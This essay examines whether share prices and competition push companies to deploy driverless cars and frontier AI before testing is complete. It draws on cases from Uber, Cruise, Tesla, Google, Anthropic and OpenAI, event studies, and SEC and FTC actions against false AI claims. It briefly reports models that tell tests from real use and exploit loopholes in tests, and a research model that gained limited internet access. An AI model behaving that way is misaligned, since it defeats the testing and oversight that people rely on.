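On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

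The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator in emergencies.

Volvo's own automatic braking might have saved her. In simulations of 20 variations of her movements, it avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. But it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within about nine months of the crash. Uber could presumably have delayed putting the cars on public roads until they were solved.

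Uber most clearly traded safety for speed in its staffing. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording easier. Its self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In the year before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, yet managers seldom checked in-car videos unless someone reported a problem.

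*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that a manager in the unit had also emailed a warning to Uber's executives days before the crash. The manager wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents, gives the best account of why Uber's self-driving unit was in a hurry. The unit cost at least $600 million a year and lagged behind its rivals. Its leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it, so they planned a demonstration ride for him around April 2018 and a public demonstration at the end of the year. The product team asked for no more than one "bad experience"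 per ride in the public demonstration.

Two days after that request, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve sharply on its own. They said sudden moves could endanger other drivers. An employee pointed out that gentler driving would also make for a smoother ride, but this suspicion doesn't establish the engineers' motive. Some staff also earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people received them and that it had since abolished them.

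Uber was a private company at the time of the crash, so no share price was involved. News that it had filed confidentially to go public came only in December 2018, almost nine months later. Much like the managers in Stein's models, the unit's leaders needed to impress someone who could judge a ride more easily than months of testing, but in their case that person was their own boss. The case is strong evidence that a company can cut precautions to go faster, and it shows that this can happen without a stock market listing.

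### Cruise and General Motors

General Motors (GM) owned about 80% of Cruise. In October 2021, GM (2021) told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, more than a third of GM's average annual revenue at the time. According to allegations in a later investor lawsuit, summarised by a judge in FindLaw's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, told investors the same day that Cruise had left the "R&D phase". Cruise launched its commercial service in San Francisco the following year.

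Ammann's successor, Kyle Vogt, joined GM's earnings calls and predicted that Cruise would have a million cars by 2030, according to The New York Times' *Cruise Grew Fast and Angered Regulators. Now It's Dealing With the Fallout* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise was also supposed to earn $1 billion in 2025, although it had lost almost $6 billion since the end of 2019. One person who worked there told Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup...*, that the internal goal was to reach $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023.

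That last goal would have required very fast growth. Cruise charged an average of $10.50 a ride and had about 400 driverless cars. To collect $150 million a year in fares, it would have needed about 14 million rides, or 98 a day from every car. No taxi can do that, so if the $150 million figure is right, the goal put pressure on Cruise to put far more cars on the road, raise its fares or find other customers.

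Former employees disagree about whether the cars were ready. One told Mathews that Cruise had "thoroughly tested" them before the 2022 launch, with billions of simulated miles and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. This person said that small problems then led Cruise to shrink or stop the fleet. Another said the cars were not ready and that staff had said so at the time. They may disagree partly because they are describing different periods, since the favourable account covers the first few cars and several of the complaints concern the expansion in 2023.

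After a Cruise car collided with a Toyota in a bus lane, some employees proposed temporarily keeping the cars off streets with bus lanes. Former employees said Vogt refused because he thought the cars needed to learn to handle those streets. Cruise later changed the software to make such collisions less likely.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misread the event as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

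More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) published. Safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and Vogt and the chief operating officer answered that the data did not justify it. Cruise kept running driverless cars in San Francisco for three more weeks, until California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permit on 24 October. Boeing had likewise kept the 737 MAX in use after its first crash.

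Cruise also kept the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Prosecutors announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for the false report and would pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA also examined whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, and closed that inquiry with a recall.

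Cruise therefore had investors with large expectations and managers who rejected precautions, but little evidence connects the two. On the day of the suspension, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had told investors that Cruise had a "tremendous opportunity to grow". She and Ammann had also quarrelled over when Cruise should go public. These facts show that executives were thinking about investors, but not that this affected a safety decision.

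Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people to establish what Cruise had told regulators, but it left the safety of the cars to engineers. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm was also working for GM and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. If GM's executives weighed the share price against Cruise's timetable, they would have done so in those discussions.

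GM's share price hints that the stock market mattered less than the targets suggest. The investors who sued say that Cruise's $30 billion valuation in early 2021 was more than half of GM's, so GM's 80% stake would have been worth over 40% of GM's market value. Yet by their own account, GM's shares fell only about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3% on the three occasions when bad news about Cruise came out, or roughly 10% in total. These falls include any effect of GM's quarterly results and the strike then under way at its factories. Either investors expected Cruise to recover, or they had already lost most of their faith in it by October 2023. If they had lost faith, Cruise's managers had little share price gain left to protect.

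Funding was a more immediate worry. GM was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, 42% more than a year earlier, and an analyst told The New York Times that GM would have to put in or raise more money. Managers who need new funding have a reason to show growth, whether the money comes from a parent company, private backers or the stock market. GM eventually stopped funding robotaxi development, a decision that Fortune (2025) reports would save the company about $1 billion a year.

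The lawsuit is unlikely to reveal much more about GM's role. In February 2026 the judge dismissed GM and its executives from the case because others had made the statements about Cruise's readiness that were still at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026).

### Tesla's launch date

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, comes closest to the manager described earlier who promises investors a product by a certain date. He said on an earnings call in January 2025 that Tesla would start selling unsupervised driverless rides in Austin that June. Tesla started on time, on 22 June, with a small fleet and invited passengers, but it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to watch over the ride. Its shares rose about 8% on the next trading day, while the overall market rose about 1%.

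A few cars in one city could not earn enough to matter to a company of Tesla's size, so investors were presumably paying for what the launch implied about the future. One day's rise in such a volatile share is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the market rewards a launch on schedule. Investors bid up the shares even though the rides were supervised, which suggests that Tesla didn't have to drop every precaution to get the reward. The rise doesn't show whether Tesla would have tested for longer without the June deadline.

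Investors had earlier sued Tesla, saying its claims about self-driving had propped up the share price. A judge dismissed the case, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*. The suit concerned whether Tesla had misled its shareholders, so even a victory for them would not have proved that the company put a system on the road too early.

### Frontier models

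A premature launch is harder to define for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, than for driverless cars. There is seldom a single accident to investigate, as there is after a car crash, and one model serves many purposes that need different tests.

Investors' interest is clearest in the case of Google's chatbot Bard, which Google announced in February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. When Reuters pointed out the mistake two days after the announcement, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

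Investors were probably less worried about the astronomy error than about Google falling behind Microsoft. A company that loses value for that reason has a motive to move faster as well as to check its facts. But only selected testers could use Bard at the time, so Google had rushed an advertisement without putting anyone in danger.

#### Anthropic's commitments and its need for money

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were promises to stop work under certain conditions whatever its competitors did. It had no public share price to protect at the time. It did not submit a confidential draft of its plan to list on the stock market until 1 June, and it had not yet set a price or a number of shares (Anthropic, 2026).

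Anthropic did have private investors. Days before the June filing, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. The new money bought about 6.7% of the company. Stein's formula applies equally to shares sold privately and on an exchange. With the invented figures used earlier, a company that sells 6.7% of itself will give up long-term projects returning as much as 34%, when it ought to accept anything above 10%. But investors in Stein's model see only total earnings, whereas someone about to invest billions can ask for test results that the public never sees. Private investors who ask for those results may therefore push less towards haste than the formula implies.

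Anthropic's spending plans are another source of pressure. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) describes a securities filing of 2 November, in which the company reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly, so a long delay to a new model would make them harder to meet as well as reduce sales. Anthropic would face this pressure even if it never listed, though a company preparing to sell shares also has reason to show investors that growth will continue.

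On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped commitments. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so their objections probably differed.

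A developer can make a serious case for dropping a promise to pause even if rivals continue. If it stops and its customers move to a less careful rival, the world may be no safer, and the developer loses the income that pays for its safety research. But every developer can use this argument, so it leads to the same trap as in Stein's model, where nobody wants to be the first to stop.

The statement is evidence of what informed people think about Anthropic, but neither it nor the filing identifies a model that the company released before finishing its tests. The February decision loosened a future constraint at a time when competition and the need for capital both favoured doing so. The sequence of events does not show which mattered more.

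#### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are evidence that an AI company can stop work despite competition. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), along with new rules that require a review before staff can use a research model and another before its release.

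These pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage against Anthropic and others competing for the same customers. But they were short, the second followed an incident, and they interrupted the development of future models without withdrawing a product from customers. A company may well stop for eleven days after an incident and still cut a month from its ordinary testing. The pauses therefore disprove only the strongest version of the claim about competition.

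#### The International AI Safety Report

The broadest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on drafts, but the independent writing team had the final say. The report synthesises existing research, so each finding is only as strong as the studies behind it.

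Its most relevant finding is that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer that tests for as many weeks as it did last year may therefore learn less about how its model will behave. The added chance of failure from deploying now instead of waiting would then rise even if nobody hurried, and managers could easily underestimate it because the test results look good.

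Bengio and colleagues also report that in 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards rather than wait. That may have been reasonable if the safeguards work well, but it shows that unresolved doubt about a grave risk does not by itself prevent a release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

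### Other reasons to hurry

| Case | Public share price at the time? | Precaution dropped or refused | Best-documented pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | No | Second operator in each test car | Fear of closure, rivals' lead |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes, GM's | Avoiding streets with bus lanes, grounding the fleet | Growth targets, race with Waymo |
| Tesla, 2025 | Yes | None identified | Launch date given to investors |
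| Google's Bard, 2023 | Yes | Checking an advertisement | Microsoft's rival chatbot |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No | Promise to pause alone | Competition, need for capital |

Competition for customers appears in nearly every case and explains more than share prices do. At Cruise, Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, as Uber had dominated its smaller rival Lyft. Cruise and Waymo both belonged to listed companies, but Cruise was the first of the two to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and California suspended only Cruise's permit. Having a listed parent is evidently not enough to make a company rush. Waymo was a tiny part of Alphabet, however, while GM had told investors that Cruise might one day bring in $50 billion a year. If the stock market did make a difference, it would have been through promises that were large relative to the company making them.

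Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a similar view of frontier AI by theoretical argument. Trout lists forces that could lead developers to take too little care, including a race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from any safety research a company pays for. Managers' interest in short-term profit has its own heading in the article's general list of such forces, but not in its analysis of frontier AI. Trout works for an AI insurer, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers need insurance. Still, the list gives several reasons to expect haste that don't depend on the stock market.

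Competition and investor pressure are also hard to separate, because investors care about market share. When Alphabet's shares fell after the Bard advertisement, investors were judging how well the company could compete for customers. A manager who hurries to beat a rival may be thinking of customers, the share price, or both. The two explanations differ mainly in what they predict for unlisted companies, and the cases of Uber and Anthropic suggest that those companies hurry too.

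Rivalry between states plausibly influences frontier models, since governments regard them as important to military and economic power. A developer can argue that delay at home would give a foreign competitor the lead. This argument may make governments more reluctant to insist on testing, but such rivalry does little to explain why Uber removed the second operator from its cars or why Cruise kept its cars on streets with bus lanes.

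The last explanation is that managers sincerely believed in their products. Vogt often spoke about deaths caused by human drivers, and former employees said he thought expanding Cruise faster would save more lives. If the cars were safer than human drivers, waiting would have led to more deaths, and even a manager with no interest in the share price would have hurried. But the evidence that they were safer was limited. In April 2023 Cruise reported that its cars had driven just over a million miles in San Francisco without a safety driver. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect even a driver several times as dangerous as the average to cover a million miles without a death.

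## Do share prices punish AI failures enough to offset the reward?

The fall in a company's share price after an AI failure is probably too small to offset the reward for announcing AI adoption. Share prices seem to fall when an AI system fails in public, but after cyber-attacks, the best-studied comparison, the average fall is under 1% and may be due to chance. A manager deciding whether to launch early will also discount any such loss because the system may not fail, and if it does, people may not notice or blame the company.

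In theory, the share price could discourage companies from deploying too early before any accident happens. In the deploy-or-wait example, cutting testing short adds a 4% chance of a failure that would cost the company $200 million. Investors who knew about the shortened testing would take $8 million off the company's value on the day of the launch. That loss would matter even to a manager who cares only about today's share price and would otherwise ignore a failure that might come years later. This works only if investors can see how much testing a company has done, or at least infer it from something they can see.

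*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that investors do guess. Ceccarelli and Wang sorted US-listed companies outside the technology sector by their ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance record. From the day before ChatGPT's release to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth had an average CAR of −2.9% and the best-rated fifth about +1.0%. The gap was still about four percentage points after they accounted for how much each company stood to gain from AI, and ratings mattered more at companies with greater exposure to AI. Scores for privacy and data security had the strongest link to returns. Options that pay out only if a share collapses also became relatively more expensive at companies with poor social ratings, while analysts' profit forecasts did not diverge. Investors apparently feared rare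 disasters more than a gradual loss of profit.

Ceccarelli and Wang explain the pattern with a simple model:

chance of a disaster = baseline + η × AI use × (1 − quality of risk management)²

AI use and risk-management quality both run from 0 to 1, and η measures how dangerous AI is when poorly managed. Because the shortfall in quality is squared, a company that goes from no risk management to halfway up the scale removes three-quarters of its AI-related risk. The returns fit this pattern. The worst-rated fifth of companies did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, while companies above the middle hardly differed.

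Four percentage points would be $200 million for the $5 billion company, twenty times the $10 million it might gain from talking about AI. But an ESG rating describes a company's general record, and skipping a month of tests on one product won't change it. The finding shows that investors can price the risk of AI failures, but not that they can tell a hasty launch from a careful one. It also comes mainly from data on one fortnight, although the pattern recurred in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

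The penalty doesn't seem to have lasted either. Among companies with high AI exposure, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated shares and bet against the best-rated ones returned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret the return as compensation for the risk of a disaster. That can explain only a small part of the return, because investors who demanded an extra 55% over two years would first have marked the shares down by more than a third.

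### When an AI system fails

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, found that the failures lowered share prices. Prices fell more at small companies than at large ones, and more after recent failures than after older ones. Failures of accuracy led to the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. The abstract doesn't give an average loss.

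Investors therefore reacted more strongly to systems that gave wrong answers than to systems that put people in danger. That makes sense if they were mainly concerned with how many customers would leave. But the 120 failures were split into four groups, averaging 30 each, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger short-term loss, averaging 21.04% at five US companies. A loss of that size would take more than $1 billion off the value of the $5 billion company. Ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain it. If the five shares moved independently with a daily standard deviation of 2%, their average return over ten trading days would typically be within three percentage points of zero.

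Five companies are too few to generalise from. An average loss of 21% could mean that all five lost about that much, or that two lost 53% each and three lost nothing. A bank also seldom loses a fifth of its value without other bad news. Durongkadej and colleagues found higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow at the affected companies, which could mean that AI failures weaken banks or that weak banks have more AI failures. The financial industry as a whole lost only 0.13% over three days. Even a reliable average for banks would be weak evidence about companies that make medical software or driverless cars.

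### The warning from cyber-attacks

Researchers have studied cyber-attacks for much longer than AI failures, and their experience is a reason to be cautious about small samples. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average loss over three days was between 0.74% and 0.89%, depending on the method, which agrees with earlier research. The loss was statistically significant in most versions of the conventional test.

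That test divides the average loss by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is, and a ratio above about 2 counts as significant. In one version, with 126 incidents at 48 companies, the loss was 0.84% and the ratio was 2.58. But the conventional test assumes that the companies' unexplained returns are unrelated. They had an average correlation of 0.012, which sounds negligible, but 48 companies form so many pairs that it raises the standard error by a quarter:

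√(1 + 47 × 0.012) = 1.25

After this correction the ratio was 2.10. The test also assumes that shares are no more volatile around an attack than usual. When Maréchal and colleagues used the actual spread of returns around the incidents, the ratio dropped to 1.23 and the loss was no longer significant.

Cyber-attacks may still cost shareholders money. The best estimate is a loss of about 0.8%, although the corrected ratio is compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 2% to a gain of half a percent. Data breaches stood out, with a loss of about 1.3%. The average breach cost shareholders $1.9 billion, but the median was only $105 million because a few giant companies pull up the average.

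Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) reach a less sceptical conclusion in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, which covers 776 incidents at US companies in the same years. The average company lost $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Smaller effects can be detected in a sample that large, but an average in dollars is hard to interpret because $619 million is about 0.6% of the value of a $100 billion company and 12% of the value of a $5 billion one. Shares fell further when influential outlets such as the Financial Times or CNN carried the story. They also fell further after a company's first attack than after later ones. If AI failures follow the same pattern, a company that has already had one will tend to lose less from the next.

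Studies of AI failures may be even more prone to these statistical errors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and matched 1,901 of them to the filings of companies registered with the SEC. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents. A study of AI failures will therefore repeatedly include the same few shares, which often rise and fall together, so a hundred failures may provide much less information than a hundred unrelated events.

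### Customers can leave, but bystanders can't

Once a failure becomes known, investors should mark the company down by roughly:

loss in value = legal costs + cost of repairs + profit lost from customers who leave or pay less

Economists call the last item the reputational penalty. It can be large when the people harmed are customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. A family living downstream of a chemical plant doesn't buy from it, and the customers who do may be satisfied with the chemicals.

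*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Karpoff and Lott had earlier found that lost reputation made up most of the cost of corporate fraud, but fraud often cheats the people a company trades with. When a company harms outsiders, its share price seems to fall mainly because of the penalties that courts and regulators impose, so managers have little to fear from the share price if there are none.

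Many victims of AI failures are not customers of the company that made the system. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi may never have bought a ride, and a patient with a missed tumour did not choose the hospital's software. California suspended Cruise's permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, a sanction that came from the state rather than from passengers refusing to book.

But pollution is an imperfect comparison. A buyer of chemicals learns nothing about their quality from a spill, whereas a hospital that hears that diagnostic software missed tumours elsewhere learns that its own copy may be faulty, and may also fear being sued. The reputational penalty should therefore be larger for a diagnostic tool than for a polluting factory, if the hospital hears about the failure. The penalty should be close to zero when a system works well for the customer and harms someone else, as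 when a fraudster pays a social media platform to show a fake video of a celebrity.

Companies' disclosures to investors about AI risk are consistent with this. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether each company had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred, either before the incident or in its next filing. They found no such warning for 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations and for 78% of those that harmed society at large. The companies may have judged that harm to society would cost them little, though the data don't show what they paid.

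### Failures that never reach the share price

Investors can't react to a failure they never hear about. In the data from Allmendinger and colleagues, companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents, or 1.7%. The databases depend on the press for most of the rest, so failures that no journalist noticed are missing. The databases also didn't identify a company or other organisation behind 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents in which someone misused AI.

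Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no SEC-registered company, so there was usually no US share price to fall. OpenAI, which is not registered, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Private investors might still punish a failure in the next funding round, but event studies can't measure that.

Some failures are hard to trace to the AI, even when someone is badly hurt. If a radiologist and a program both miss a tumour, the patient may learn a year later that the cancer was visible, and the error will look like the radiologist's. Other failures come to light too late to affect the person who decided to launch. More than half of the recalls of AI medical devices came over a year after clearance, while the chief executives studied by Edmans and colleagues typically sold shares five days after good news.

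Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a finding by Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Investors may have marked the shares down when they read the warning, so part of the penalty came before the incident. Or a vague warning may make the failure less shocking, which would protect the share price with little effort from the company.

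### Setting the penalty against the reward

The fall in the share price after a failure is investors' estimate of the company's share of the harm plus the profit from any customers it loses, so adding the fall to that share would count the harm twice. The measured share price losses can therefore replace the invented $200 million loss (4% of the company's value) in the deploy-or-wait example. The other figures stay the same, including the 4% added chance of failure, the $5 million of extra profit from launching sooner, and the manager's weights of 0.3 on today's share price gain and 0.7 on the company's long-run profit or loss.

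| Fall in share price after a failure | Cost if it happens | Expected cost of launching early | No share price gain | $10 million gain | $60 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, as after cyber-attacks | $40 million | $1.6 million | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 4%, as in the original example | $200 million | $8 million | Wait | Launch | Launch |
| 21%, as at the five financial companies | $1.05 billion | $42 million | Wait | Wait | Wait |

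In this example, a penalty the size of the cyber-attack losses would not deter the manager from launching early, but one the size of the banks' losses would, even with a $60 million share price gain. With the larger penalty, launching early would lose the company $37 million in the long run ($42 million minus the $5 million of extra profit). After weighting, that loss counts as $25.9 million and the share price gain as $18 million. The table assumes that every failure becomes public. If only half do, a manager who expects a 4% fall launches early even without a share price gain, and one who expects a 21% fall launches early for a $60 million gain but not for a $10 million gain.

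The 0.8% estimate is much better measured than the 21% estimate, but it may understate the penalty for AI failures, because criminals cause most cyber-attacks and customers may forgive a company more readily for being robbed than for selling a faulty product. A typical penalty of a few percent is plausible. At that level, the decision to deploy depends heavily on how likely a failure is and whether anyone will trace it.

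Subtracting the average penalty from the average reward would be a mistake. Studies of announcements include every company that announced something, while studies of failures include only companies whose systems failed visibly. The reaction to an announcement also already reflects investors' guesses about later failures. The average return of −0.176% that Keil and colleagues found in Europe is therefore already net of the costs investors expected, and deducting a penalty for failures would count those costs twice. Gains from announcements are also most plausible at small companies, whereas most recorded failures belong to a few giants, for which a single incident is usually too small to matter.

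A fair comparison would follow the same companies from launch, including those whose systems never failed. Allmendinger and colleagues have released their data and suggest linking the incidents to share returns, fines and lawsuits. Researchers would also need to know how much testing each company did before launch, which incident databases don't record. If investors punish a failure equally whether the company tested for six weeks or a year, testing protects its share price only by making failures rarer.

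## What have regulators and courts done about false claims of AI use?

US regulators have punished false claims about AI since 2024, but most penalties were small and many came years after the claims. How much this helps safety depends on what the company lied about. A company accused of claiming AI it doesn't have can make the claim true by rushing to launch a system, while one accused of inventing an accuracy figure has more reason to run the tests.

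Regulators have relied on laws that predate the AI boom. Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important. The SEC enforces this law in civil cases, and under one provision it only has to show that the company was careless. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but they have to prove intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce consumer law, which forbids companies to deceive their customers. Many of the FTC's recent AI cases concern claims made to other businesses, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026).

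The FTC can also act against a company for making a claim without adequate evidence at the time, and it doesn't have to prove the claim false. A company therefore has to test its AI before advertising how accurate it is. If the company sells the system without making such claims, the law doesn't require that testing.

### Claims to investors and clients

The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against Delphia, the Toronto investment adviser, and Global Predictions, an adviser in San Francisco. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and falsely advertised AI-driven expert forecasts. According to the SEC, Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Both cases were about misleading clients and potential clients, not about a share price, but Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair,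 used them to warn listed companies. Executives might think "they will enhance their stock price by talking about their use of AI", he said in a video quoted by Fortune (2024).

The Presto Automation case relates more directly to the concern about share prices, because the company made its claims while going public. Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and it listed on Nasdaq in September 2022 by merging with a shell company. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes several deceptions. Until September 2022, every unit in use ran on a supplier's technology, which Presto called its own. Presto then introduced its own version and told investors that this version eliminated human order-taking. But the software only turned customers' speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered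 every order.

In January 2023 one Presto executive complained to colleagues that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". The company began piloting a better version that June, but people still had to enter about 70% of the orders that version took. Presto told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, without explaining that it counted only intervention by restaurant staff.

Presto received about $59 million from two sales of securities while it was misleading investors. The SEC ordered it to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine, because Presto had cooperated and taken steps to fix the problem (SEC (2025)). The order came more than three years after the first misleading statement, and by then Nasdaq had delisted the company.

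Prosecutors also accuse Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, of deceiving investors by telling them that its AI could complete purchases on any shopping site without human help. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made purchases by hand. Nate, a private company, raised about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025). Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and has pleaded not guilty.

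One allegation suggests how a false claim can lead to a hasty launch. In autumn 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached, Saniger allegedly told engineers to build bots to handle some of the purchases, although he had told investors that Nate didn't use bots. A shopping bot's mistake does little harm, but a company that has promised an automated medical service could face the same pressure to launch hastily.

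In June 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which defends companies in such cases, described Saniger's case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. Until a court rules on a contested case, nobody can be sure how much exaggeration the law allows. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) also covers Kubient, an advertising technology company that claimed in its share-offering documents that its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, Kubient had analysed no actual data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. But the criminal case centred on accounting fraud, so it is weak evidence that executives go to prison for exaggerating about AI.

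The SEC was still bringing cases in August 2026. GenesisAI, a start-up, had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors for an online marketplace for AI products. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC alleges that the company's revenue forecasts had no reasonable basis, that its customer waiting list didn't exist, and that the marketplace was never commercially viable. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000, roughly 2% of what the company had raised. Half of that payment was repayment of gains with interest.

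These sums are small by the SEC's standards. Nikola, a truck maker whose promotional video showed a prototype rolling downhill as if it were driving, agreed to pay $125 million in 2021, and Boeing later paid $200 million over its statements about the 737 MAX. Penalties also don't always last. Prosecutors separately indicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, but he received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

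More cases may follow. In an interview published by Reuters on 30 October 2026, David Woodcock, the SEC's director of enforcement, said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors. He said its main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information", according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Reuters did not name any company under examination, but it mentioned investors' worries about an AI bubble and circular deals. This suggests the SEC is focusing on the finances of AI suppliers, and it is unclear whether it will ask how well anyone tested a product.

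The best-documented cases are American. Canada's securities regulators have warned companies against AI washing, but the SEC brought the charges against Delphia, a Canadian firm. Similar enforcement records from China would be especially useful, because Wen and Guo found that investors there give AI talk a larger short-run reward than Li found in the United States.

### Claims to hospitals and schools

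False claims about AI can lose investors money, and they can also lead hospitals to rely on the systems when treating patients. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the AI makes up. The Texas Attorney General (2024) investigated and found that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have deceived hospitals.

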